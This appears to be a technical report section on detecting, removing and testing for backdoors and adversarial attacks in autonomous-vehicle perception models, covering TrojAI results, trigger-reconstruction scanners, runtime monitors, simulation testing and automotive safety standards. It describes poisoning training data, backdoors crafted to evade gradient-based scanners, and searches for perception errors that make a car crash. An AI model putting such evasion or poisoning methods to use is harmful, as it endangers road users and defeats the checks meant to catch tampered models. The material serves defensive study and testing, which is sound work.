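A developer who buys a finished model may never see its training data. The US programme TrojAI, which tested backdoor detection from 2020, concentrated on this situation and did not cover the search for poisoned data. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection software, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen.

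Weight analysis looks for anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any images. Software computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values. A separate classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses these statistics to estimate whether the model is likely to have a backdoor.

TrojAI scored such methods by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One team's weight analysis reached 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors, but only 0.75 on object detectors. In larger networks, a backdoor can be spread across more weights as many tiny changes. The method also needs a collection of comparable models to learn from, and a carmaker with its own network design would have to train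 those first. The method works better on a model fine-tuned from a public one, because the developer can subtract the original weights and examine what changed.

Outliers can also appear in a detector's raw output. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistScan, which examines the boxes before that step. A clean model proposes each class about as often as the class occurs in its training data. Poisoning can make a model more or less likely to report certain classes, even in images without a trigger.

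DistScan takes a small set of clean images and the number of training examples per class. It counts the proposed boxes in each class $c$ and turns both counts into shares, $b_c$ for the boxes and $r_c$ for the training data. With $m_c = (b_c + r_c)/2$, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left( b_c \log\frac{b_c}{m_c} + r_c \log\frac{r_c}{m_c} \right),$$

which is zero when the shares agree and grows as they diverge. The software flags a model if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

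On 288 models, this method was correct an average of 96.99% of the time, 27.32 percentage points more than the best competing method. That accuracy is somewhat inflated because the researchers set each method's threshold to whatever value gave the highest accuracy on those same models, though they also tested thresholds set from clean models alone. The attacks were also drastic. They disrupted detection across the whole scene, and the researchers kept only backdoored models whose detection score fell below 0.05 out of 1 when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides one person wearing a particular kind of shirt might barely change the class shares.

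### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for the pattern that activates the backdoor. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, dates from 2019 and was designed for classifiers. Its inputs are the model $f$ and a few clean images $X$. For each class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} \mathcal{L}\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\Big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

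The mask $m$ determines which pixels the pattern covers, $\Delta$ gives their colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term falls as the pattern makes the model classify more images as $t$. The second term sums the mask to penalise large patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

This search is close to computing an adversarial patch, but here a small result is evidence of a backdoor. Making a clean model classify every sign as a speed limit should take a large pattern. If the model has a backdoor that lets a yellow square do this, the search will find a small pattern for the speed-limit class.

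Neural Cleanse identifies unusually small masks by comparing the classes with one another. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100 and 105. The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 5. The method multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get about 7.4, then divides each mask's distance from the median by this result. The smallest mask scores $75/7.4 \approx 10$, far above the usual limit of 2, so the method flags its class as the target of a backdoor.

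Running the search for every class is slow. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this by looking for a patch that makes the model's outputs for different images as similar as possible, since a working trigger has this effect whatever its target class.

Both versions assume that the trigger is a compact patch. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a search that works against one kind of attack can fail against another. WaNet, for example, triggers its backdoor by slightly warping the whole image, so there is no patch to find. TrojAI's organisers created a similar difficulty with triggers that changed the colour of an entire image, like a photo filter.

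*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) widens the search by optimising, along with the mask and the pattern, a transformation that converts the image into another form, such as its frequencies, in which the trigger may be a simple replacement. In tests on image classifiers with eight kinds of backdoor, the triggers it reconstructed worked 95.6% of the time on average, according to Reese and colleagues.

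False alarms are harder to eliminate. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a small pattern that exploits the shortcut looks much like a backdoor trigger. Reese and colleagues call these patterns "natural trojans" and report that false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. A filter called Ex-Ray reduces them by checking whether the reconstructed pattern merely reproduces features that already distinguish the two classes. It improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Natural trojans still matter to a carmaker, because a small pattern that makes a clean model misread a sign is also a hazard.

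### Why object detectors need a different search

An object detector returns many boxes from one image, so a search for a trigger has to cover which object the attacker wants to change, what it should become and which box to attack. With ten classes, Neural Cleanse runs ten searches, one for each target class, but there are 90 ways to turn one class into another. Faster R-CNN considers about 17,100 candidate boxes per image. A trigger that makes objects vanish has no target class. In TrojAI's first object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but adapted versions of existing scanners took an average of 50 hours.

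ODSCAN, developed by a team led from Purdue University, narrows the search in stages. It takes the model and a few clean images and picks the class pairs that seem most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it places a pattern near an object and adjusts it for a few steps, trying to change all boxes to the target class. It then concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly. To avoid diffuse noise, it restricts the pattern to a polygon whose shape can change.

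The last stage has to distinguish triggers from adversarial patches, but their success rates overlap. Patches computed for a clean detector can succeed more than 50% of the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in the altered boxes.

TrojAI held two rounds on object detectors, with backdoors that deleted, added, moved or reclassified boxes:

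| | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the round | 432 | 486 |
| Variety | Two network designs, one dataset | Several designs and datasets |
| ODSCAN, ROC-AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Weight analysis, ROC-AUC | – | 0.75 |

A customised version of ODSCAN from the same group won the 2022 round by a small margin, and ODSCAN won the harder 2023 round, 21.4% ahead of the runner-up. Over 594 models from both rounds, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classifiers.

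A scanner with 94% accuracy would still give a buyer many false alarms. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is surely a far higher share than in practice. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner misclassifies 6% of both clean and backdoored models, it would flag about 61 of the 1,000, and only about one of those would have a backdoor. A positive result is therefore a reason to examine the reconstructed pattern and test it on the model, which takes much less effort than replacing a discarded model.

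ODSCAN misses attacks on the whole scene, such as *Detector Collapse*, because it looks for a local trigger that turns one class into another. DistScan is meant to detect these attacks. Django, another scanner that reconstructs triggers for object detectors, also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send images to a supplier's system can't use it.

Lane models are even harder to check for backdoors. Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose trigger pattern is abnormally small compared with those for the other classes. A lane model's output has no classes, so Han and colleagues ruled out Neural Cleanse for their cone backdoor. A developer could search for a small pattern that bends the lane to the left, but would have no patterns for other classes to compare it with, so any pattern the search found might be an ordinary adversarial patch.

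### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. It measures each neuron's average activity on clean images. The trigger may activate neurons that are mostly inactive on these images, so the method removes the least active ones and then retrains the rest of the model on clean data.

Han and colleagues tried this on the lane network SCNN, deleting neurons from a layer of 1,024. Accuracy, in per cent of lane points, changed as follows:

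| Neurons deleted | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from wrong labels, clean images | 94.4 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 77.7 |
| Backdoor from wrong labels, cones present | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.1 | 63.4 |
| Backdoor from rescaling, clean images | 87.9 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| Backdoor from rescaling, cones present | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.2 | 61.3 | 52.6 |

Pruning did not remove the backdoor, since accuracy with the cones present never rose towards the level for clean images. The two rows of each pair come closer together only because the network gets worse at finding any lanes. (Accuracy with the cones starts at around 70% because the attack bends only the car's own lane, and the measure counts every lane.) The backdoor evidently didn't depend on the quiet neurons, perhaps because a network that has learned to react to cones uses neurons that also respond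 to ordinary objects. The test covers one layer of one network, and the figures don't show how much the retraining contributed.

TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

$S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is accuracy on clean data. A repair that removes the whole backdoor but halves the accuracy scores 0.5, the same as one that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy. On image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, and the attack still worked on 24% of triggered images. Pruning also reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%, so a developer who prunes as a precaution may ruin a good model.

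Newer methods retrain more aggressively. Selective amnesia first trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean data. Reese and colleagues consider it promising but conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. On driving models, too, retraining only weakened the mud trigger, and none of six representative defences worked reliably against the segmentation backdoors of Zhang and colleagues.

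### Checking each frame in use

The remaining option is to leave the model alone and look for triggers in the images it receives. STRIP, an early method for classifiers, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the predicted class changes. The class varies for an ordinary image but stays the same when the image contains a trigger. Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP can't check a lane model. Detector Cleanse adapted the idea to object detectors but assumes that the defender knows how the attack works.

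Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, introduced TRACE, which needs neither that knowledge nor access to the weights. (They are not the Zhangs of the segmentation study.) TRACE blends the incoming image $x$ with a series of background pictures $\delta_i$ and records the detector's confidence $F$ in each object $o$:

$$V(o) = \text{Var}_i\Big[F_o\big((1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\delta_i\big)\Big].$$

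Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real car changes when the background does. A backdoored detector links a trigger for a false object directly to a label and needs no context to detect it. In one example with 50 backgrounds and $\alpha = 0.15$, the confidence in such a trigger had a variance of 0.008, clearly lower than for ordinary objects. TRACE uses the lowest confidence variance among the objects in an image as its warning sign.

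This method can't find a trigger that makes objects vanish, because a missing object has no confidence to measure. TRACE therefore also adds small foreground objects to the image. If the image contains such a trigger, detections vary more than usual, because the trigger suppresses whatever is near it.

Stop signs complicate backdoor detection in driving because they are uniformly red, always have the same shape and need little context, so a detector recognises them with the same steady confidence as it does a trigger. When confidence in an object is suspiciously stable, TRACE compares the object with reference pictures of its class and ignores it if it matches. A stop sign with a yellow square on it may still count as a match, depending on how strict the comparison is.

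Across three datasets and seven attacks, TRACE improved the ROC-AUC by 30% over earlier methods. It would be difficult to use in a moving car, however, because with 50 backgrounds per frame and 20 frames per second, the detector would have to run 1,000 times a second for the background test alone. At that frame rate, a method that wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000 would raise 72 false alarms an hour. A car also can't reject a suspicious image, as an online service can, because it still has to detect what is ahead. Running the test later, on recorded frames in which the car behaved oddly, would avoid these problems but couldn't prevent the first accident.

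One TrojAI team corrected the model's internal activity instead of rejecting the image. Its software learned what a trigger does inside a network from street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and compares each new image with 300 reference images. In the round where pruning scored 0.52, rejecting images scored 0.79 and correcting the activity scored 0.97. The attack success rate fell to 7%, while clean models kept 98% accuracy. However, the training and test models came from the same programme and handled similar images. In another test, the attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different domain.

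### An attacker who knows the defence

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the method can try to violate that assumption. Trigger reconstruction follows gradients, which lead to the trigger only if the model's output changes gradually as the input pattern gets closer to the trigger. A TrojAI team developed GRASP, a training technique that changes how the model responds to patterns near the trigger. Gradient-based searches failed to find the resulting backdoors, which still worked.

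Conditional backdoors make the search larger. TrojAI's organisers built triggers that worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, like the segmentation backdoor that required a red car.

An attacker can also use a weaker backdoor, since a trigger that works one time in three may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly. Most tests use models in which the trigger nearly always works. TrojAI tested weaker backdoors only in language models. In a question-answering round, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 on weak backdoors. In another round, four detectors had separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors.

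TRACE's developers report that it withstood attacks designed to evade it. Engineers can check a tuned controller's amplification without knowing the trigger, but no comparable check exists for a large perception network.

Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters while the model is in use and continuous monitoring. They also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the benefit varied on models held back for a final check. An attacker may know how to evade one method, but doing so can make the backdoor easier to find with another. For example, a whole-scene attack that evades ODSCAN still causes the shift in class shares that DistScan measures.

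## Testing resistance in simulation, on tracks and on the road

A developer who has reconstructed a possible trigger, or copied a patch from a published paper, has to run the driving system on the altered input to find out how the car will respond. Shen and colleagues put the price of a single test vehicle at about $250,000, whereas replaying a recorded drive costs almost nothing, so most tests don't use a real car.

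| Test | What it can reveal about manipulation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded frames | Whether a pattern or trigger makes the model err, over thousands of images | How the car's reaction changes what it senses next |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors lead to a crash, in scenes too dangerous to stage | Any effect of light, heat or optics that nobody has programmed |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the car's own computer copes in time | Real sensors and a real road |
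| Closed track | Whether a printed patch, lamp or laser works on the complete car | Normal traffic, and most weather and light |
| Public road | Ordinary errors and false alarms | Dangerous attacks, which testers can't responsibly stage |

The boundary between the first two rows is blurred. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts the benchmark NAVSIM v1 as open-loop, although it includes a simulation, because the model plans once and gets no feedback as the plan is carried out. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, and its traffic reacts to the tested car. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car react but replays the other vehicles from recordings. If the tested car brakes for a false pedestrian, a replayed car behind may hit it where a human driver would have stopped, so the test could exaggerate the harm.

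A simulator's accuracy also depends on the attack. Shen and colleagues compared detections of an attacked stop sign in 20 real drives with those in a simulator and found an average correlation of 0.75, so the simulator accounted for a little more than half of the variation (0.75² ≈ 0.56). They considered this sufficient for research on such attacks. The result is little guide to how well simulators reproduce attacks on the camera itself, such as L-HAWK, whose simulated success rate more than doubled once its developers added ripples measured from a real lens.

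Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the simulator to the computer that would sit in the car. In *FaultGene* (2026), the CARLA simulator runs on a workstation and sends camera images 10 times a second to the driving computer, which returns commands that move the simulated car. The frame rate matters when testing attacks that hide objects, because a tracker that tolerates six missed frames keeps an object twice as long at 10 frames per second as at 20. Testing on this hardware can also expose attacks that slow the computer down, so *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measures computing load and responsiveness as well as changes in steering.

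### The same disturbances on a computer and on a street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked how well tests on recorded data predict results on the road. They applied 72 disturbances, including fog, blur and missing lidar points, to recorded data. They then drove a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre public street at 20 km/h while software altered its live sensor data, so that the car reacted to simulated snow. One of the two systems was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images, and the other used lidar to find obstacles and had a separate planner.

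Between these two stages, they replayed recordings on the car's own computer, mainly to exclude disturbances that were too slow to apply live. Two published snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, far over the limit of 0.2 seconds.

For the camera network, the steering error on recorded images had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the disturbances in the same order. None of the five worst settings on recorded images was among the five worst on the street. Simulated raindrops caused about 3.5 times the average squared steering error of a glass-like blur, yet the car finished its route with the raindrops at full strength and oversteered at three strengths of the blur.

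The lidar results were even harder to predict. Under one kind of random noise, the detector still made 96% of its usual detections on recorded data, but on the street the car failed at all three noise strengths. During the lidar runs, vehicles briefly vanished from the detector's output and reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

Nobody had optimised these disturbances to cause errors, and the team seems to have driven most settings only once. The results still give reason to doubt any ranking of attacks based only on recorded frames. After retraining on disturbed images, the camera network completed all 12 runs with real mud, glare, raindrops or a wet road, while the original network completed one. The team did not test the retrained network against computed patches.

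### Searching for a small error that causes a crash

Testing against a list of known disturbances can't uncover a weakness to anything that isn't on the list. A search method uses the result of each simulated drive to choose what to try next. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) built one in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* from the boundary attack, which other researchers had devised for image classifiers. The attack starts with an input so wrong that the system already fails, then moves that input towards the correct one for as long as the failure persists.

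Here the input is the planner's picture of the traffic. If $y$ is the true scene and $\hat{y}$ the perceived one, a score $m(\hat{y}, y)$ rates the perception, with 1 for a perfect result. The function $r(\tau)$ is negative when the resulting drive $\tau$ breaks a rule, for example by ending in a collision. The search looks for

$$\max_{\hat{y}}\; m(\hat{y}, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad r(\tau) < 0,$$

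which is the best-looking perception that still makes the car crash.

The search begins by deleting one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive. If the car then crashes, the search shortens this gap by bisection, first moving its start to the halfway point and running the drive again. If the car still crashes, the search keeps the shorter gap and halves it again. If not, it moves the start back by half the distance. Finding the start to the nearest tenth of a second in a 10-second drive takes about seven runs, since there are about 100 possible starts and $2^7 = 128$. The search then does the same for the end of the gap.

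In the second phase, the search makes random changes. It restores some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and angle, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes. Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios, using a score that penalises long gaps in particular:

| | Missed detections after bisection | After random search | Average position error (m) |
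|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 172 | 63 | 0.55 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Left turn | 48 | 1 | 0.12 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection was enough to cause a collision when the planner also received slightly wrong positions and angles. Some sequences shifted a vehicle's detected position a little further each time, pulling the tracker's estimate with it, which is close to what ControlLoc is designed to do.

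Random testing had not revealed this. Before the search, the team had tuned the system until it survived 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors in every scenario. Most of the sequences the search then found scored better than 99% of that detector's results on recorded scenes.

Such sequences may be rare on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to them, the share that still caused a crash fell quickly. An attacker would choose the errors deliberately, but would need some way to produce them at the right moments. The researchers changed the detector's output directly, so their experiment doesn't show that a patch or a lamp could cause these errors. The other vehicles also followed paths computed in advance, although the researchers saw little difference from a full simulation in these scenarios.

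### Patches against complete driving agents

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues started from the camera image instead. They placed computed patches in CARLA and let three complete driving agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) drive towards them, without changing the agents' code.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. TCP stopped in each of three repeats but drove past a patch of random noise. Patches designed to steer the car failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the direction the networks chose. Both agents have a rule that overrides the network when its path points too far from the next GPS waypoint. With this rule switched off, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still stayed on course, probably because of its controller.

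The steering patches would have counted as successes in a test on recorded frames. The GPS rule, which its designers added to correct ordinary mistakes, rules out steering attacks on TCP in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule can't prevent the stopping attack, because a stopped car hasn't left its route.

CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the simulated patches, so the researchers switched off the lighting effects on them. This gave the simulated patches an advantage over printed ones, because sun and shadows would change how a patch looks on a real road.

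### Disturbing two images a second

*AD²*, published in February 2026, tests two other agents in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks alter only the camera images. The first attack imitates the blur that sound can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second adds faint computed changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there, and the third imitates electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. The researchers apply each attack at every step of the simulation, every 4th step or every 11th. At 20 steps a second, attacking every 11th step disturbs fewer than two images per second.

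The driving score combines progress with penalties:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and each violation $j$ multiplies the score by a factor $p_j$. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. At the strongest setting of each attack, the scores were:

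| | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Blurring every 11th image led Transfuser into two collisions with vehicles, as shown by its penalty of 0.36 ($0.6 \times 0.6$, a factor of 0.6 for each collision). With every 4th image blurred, it had three collisions, and its penalty of 0.18 means that one was with a pedestrian.

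Each value seems to come from a single drive along the same 1,130-metre route, so individual results mean little. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one. It drove so cautiously in the clean run that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, but it finished the route in several attacked runs. The overall pattern is more convincing, because across all settings, including the weaker ones, the agents committed at least one violation in 20 of the 24 drives with intermittent attacks and in neither of the two clean drives. More clean drives would show how often these agents crash without an attack.

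### Checks while the car is driving

*AD²* also presents a monitor that looks for such disturbances. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, since a real object in the overlap should look consistent in both images. It also compares each set of images with the previous one, since a street changes little in a twentieth of a second. A small network uses these comparisons to classify each sample as normal or as one of the three attacks. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from a different route, of which 1,780 were clean. The network has 1.1 million weights and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. CyberDet, the best of the older detectors in the comparison, scored 98.1% with 23.5 million weights.

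The perfect score applies to simulated images and to the same three attacks used to train the monitor. The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio signals, but they leave testing this to future work.

Other monitors check detected objects instead of images. Suppose ControlLoc shifts the box around a vehicle sideways by 60 cm between two frames. At 20 frames per second, the vehicle would have to move sideways at 12 metres per second, which no car can do. A monitor could reject this jump even though the tracker accepts it. But boxes also jump when there is no attack, for example when a lorry hides half of a car, so the limit on movement between frames can't be too strict. An end-to-end agent may have no boxes to check, which is why the monitor in *AD²* works directly on images.

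A monitor can also compare camera and lidar results if the fusion design keeps them separate. Simple rules can help too, as the GPS check did for TCP.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds a check on the software, tested on a small-scale car. The car's computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the perception model's file and compares it with a stored value. If someone has swapped or edited the file, the hashes differ and the car can switch to a backup. The check would miss a backdoor that entered through poisoned training data, because the backdoor was already in the file when the developer calculated the stored hash.

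### When the alarm is false

The car also needs a way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. *AD²* suggests a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop, but does not build one. Stopping is not always safe, because a vehicle behind may hit the car, as happened in the simulated test of an independent emergency brake. An attacker who knows that a car stops whenever it detects tampering could also set off the alarm to block a road.

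CyberDet wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean samples. In a car that checked 20 frames per second, that would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce that number, but it would also miss an attack on every 11th frame, which never causes two alarms in a row.

Counting alarms over a short period works better. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, independently each time, and the car reacts only to three flags within two seconds, or 40 frames. The chance of three or more false flags in a given period is about

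$$\binom{40}{3} \times 0.001^3 \approx 0.00001.$$

With 1,800 such periods in an hour, the car would react wrongly about once every 60 hours instead of 72 times an hour. The actual rate would be higher than once every 60 hours because real false alarms would cluster, since low sun can trigger them for many frames in a row. The car would still catch an attack on every 11th frame, but only at the third disturbed frame, 1.1 seconds after the first. At 25 mph, it travels 12 metres in that time.

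### What three runs can prove

In the test on production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed in all three runs. If an attack has a true success rate $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

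For three runs, the limit is 63%. An attack that works more often than not could therefore have failed three times by chance.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 299 | 1.0 |

To support a limit of 1%, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 runs without a single success. If they allow for one success, they need 473 runs. Doing 299 runs for all 30 combinations would take 8,970 drives, about a hundred times as many as the researchers made. Even a 1% limit is weak for a sign on a busy road, because if a thousand vulnerable cars pass it each day, up to ten of them could miss it.

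The same calculation gives a minimum rate when every run succeeds. Three successes in three runs, as with the patch that stopped TCP, support a true success rate of at least 37%. Similarly, the monitor in *AD²* raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.17%, or about 120 an hour at 20 frames per second.

The weak point of this limit is its assumption that the runs are independent. Three drives on the same sunny afternoon share the same light, so they provide less evidence of how often the attack succeeds in general than three drives in different weather. A simulator can produce 299 runs overnight, but if they differ only in tiny details, they are worth little more than a single run. In either case, the limit applies only to the attack tested, so a car that passes 299 runs with one patch may fail on its first run with another.

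### Who runs such tests

Results are hard to compare when every team chooses its own cars, speeds and scenes. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed a shared platform called PASS, and Wong and colleagues want a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit driving agents. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links CARLA to physical vehicles. The platform offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and supports cars from Tesla, Xiaomi and Xpeng, but the paper reports no results for any of them.

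The US Department of Transportation funded the study by Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, which attacked research models in CARLA and illustrated one resulting collision. All four are research projects, not official tests that a car has to pass before sale or independent ratings of cars already on the road.

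The term "adversarial testing" can also mislead anyone comparing developers' claims. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which combines a real car with virtual traffic, it means the surrounding vehicles drive more aggressively as the tested car copes better. A car could do well in such a test without encountering an adversarial patch, a laser or a backdoor trigger.

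## How developers assess and document the risk

A carmaker can't run 299 drive-past tests of every published patch in every kind of weather, so it has to decide which threats to test, which to prevent in some other way and which to accept, and then record its reasons. Several industry standards describe how to do this, but each starts from a different cause of harm, and neither a poisoned image nor a sign with an adversarial patch fits neatly under any one of them.

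### Five standards and the gaps between them

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) assigns malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic parts to ISO 26262 and deliberate interference to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as a camera failing to pick out a pedestrian against low sun.

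ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adds guidance on unsafe behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in a car's AI elements (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024). UL 4600 covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Standard | Cause or task it covers | Example from this field |
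|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning electronics | A camera that stops sending images |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses in a system that works as designed | A fence whose bars confuse a stereo camera |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Deliberate attack | A patch on a sign, a dishonest supplier |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI models and their data | Wrong or missing labels |
| UL 4600 | The overall safety argument | Evidence that the car copes with altered signs |

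*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how vehicle safety standards treat the weaknesses of neural networks. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't mention neural networks explicitly. UL 4600 names adversarial weaknesses and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, while ISO/PAS 8800 recommends robustness tests and redundancy. Even with these standards, a company has to decide which of its teams will deal with adversarial inputs.

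Safety and cybersecurity teams can both easily overlook an adversarial patch. A safety team working to ISO 21448 may ask how often a condition occurs in normal driving, and a computed adversarial pattern almost never appears there. The cybersecurity team mostly protects computers, keys and networks. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that threat-analysis methods for cars operate mainly at the level of architecture, software and networks, and a patch on a sign changes none of these.

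Poisoned data can pass both quality and security checks. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance, and a data team that follows it will look for gaps and mistakes. But if the team accepts up to 1% wrong labels, the 20 poisoned images that distorted lane detection in Han and colleagues' experiment would fall within that limit, since they made up only 0.55% of the dataset. The security team can verify that the files came from the supplier and weren't altered in transit, but this doesn't help if the supplier is the attacker.

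ISO/PAS 8800 does little to bring the two teams together. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, and its table of related publications in ISO's *Road vehicles* lists five documents but not ISO/SAE 21434. One of the five, ISO/IEC TR 5469, provides an indirect link. *Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements* (Zachos and Seifert, 2025) reports that it includes resilience to adversarial and malicious input among six desirable properties. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, so a direct reference to ISO/SAE 21434 could be added.

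Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint analysis in which safety and security engineers start from the same description of the system. Their example sets aside the training pipeline because neural-network weaknesses don't directly affect it, and rates poisoned images under the model's behaviour instead. The analysis still includes the risk but omits the supplier, where a developer could most easily intervene.

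### A threat analysis of two attacks

The method in ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard specifies what to do but not how. The team defines the item, meaning the function under analysis, and lists its assets, meaning anything worth protecting. The team then describes the possible damage and how an attacker could cause it. It rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack, combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and chooses how to treat the risk.

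If the item is a robotaxi's camera perception, a developer might consider two threats. In the first, an employee of a firm that films and labels street scenes leaves out the boxes around people wearing a particular T-shirt, as Ma and colleagues did in an experiment. The asset is the integrity of the training data, and the damage is a collision with a pedestrian wearing that shirt. In the second, someone sticks a computed pattern on a stop sign. The asset is the integrity of the perception output, and the damage is a collision at the junction.

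The standard rates impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. Either attack could kill someone, so both get the top safety rating, even though the backdoor would be in every car that runs the model and the patch affects only cars that pass one junction. EVITA, an older method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs also describe, gives fatal injuries a 3 and raises the score to 4 when they affect several vehicles.

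Feasibility is harder to rate. The most detailed of the standard's three example methods adds up points for five factors, and more points mean more effort for the attacker. Breier and Hou list the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
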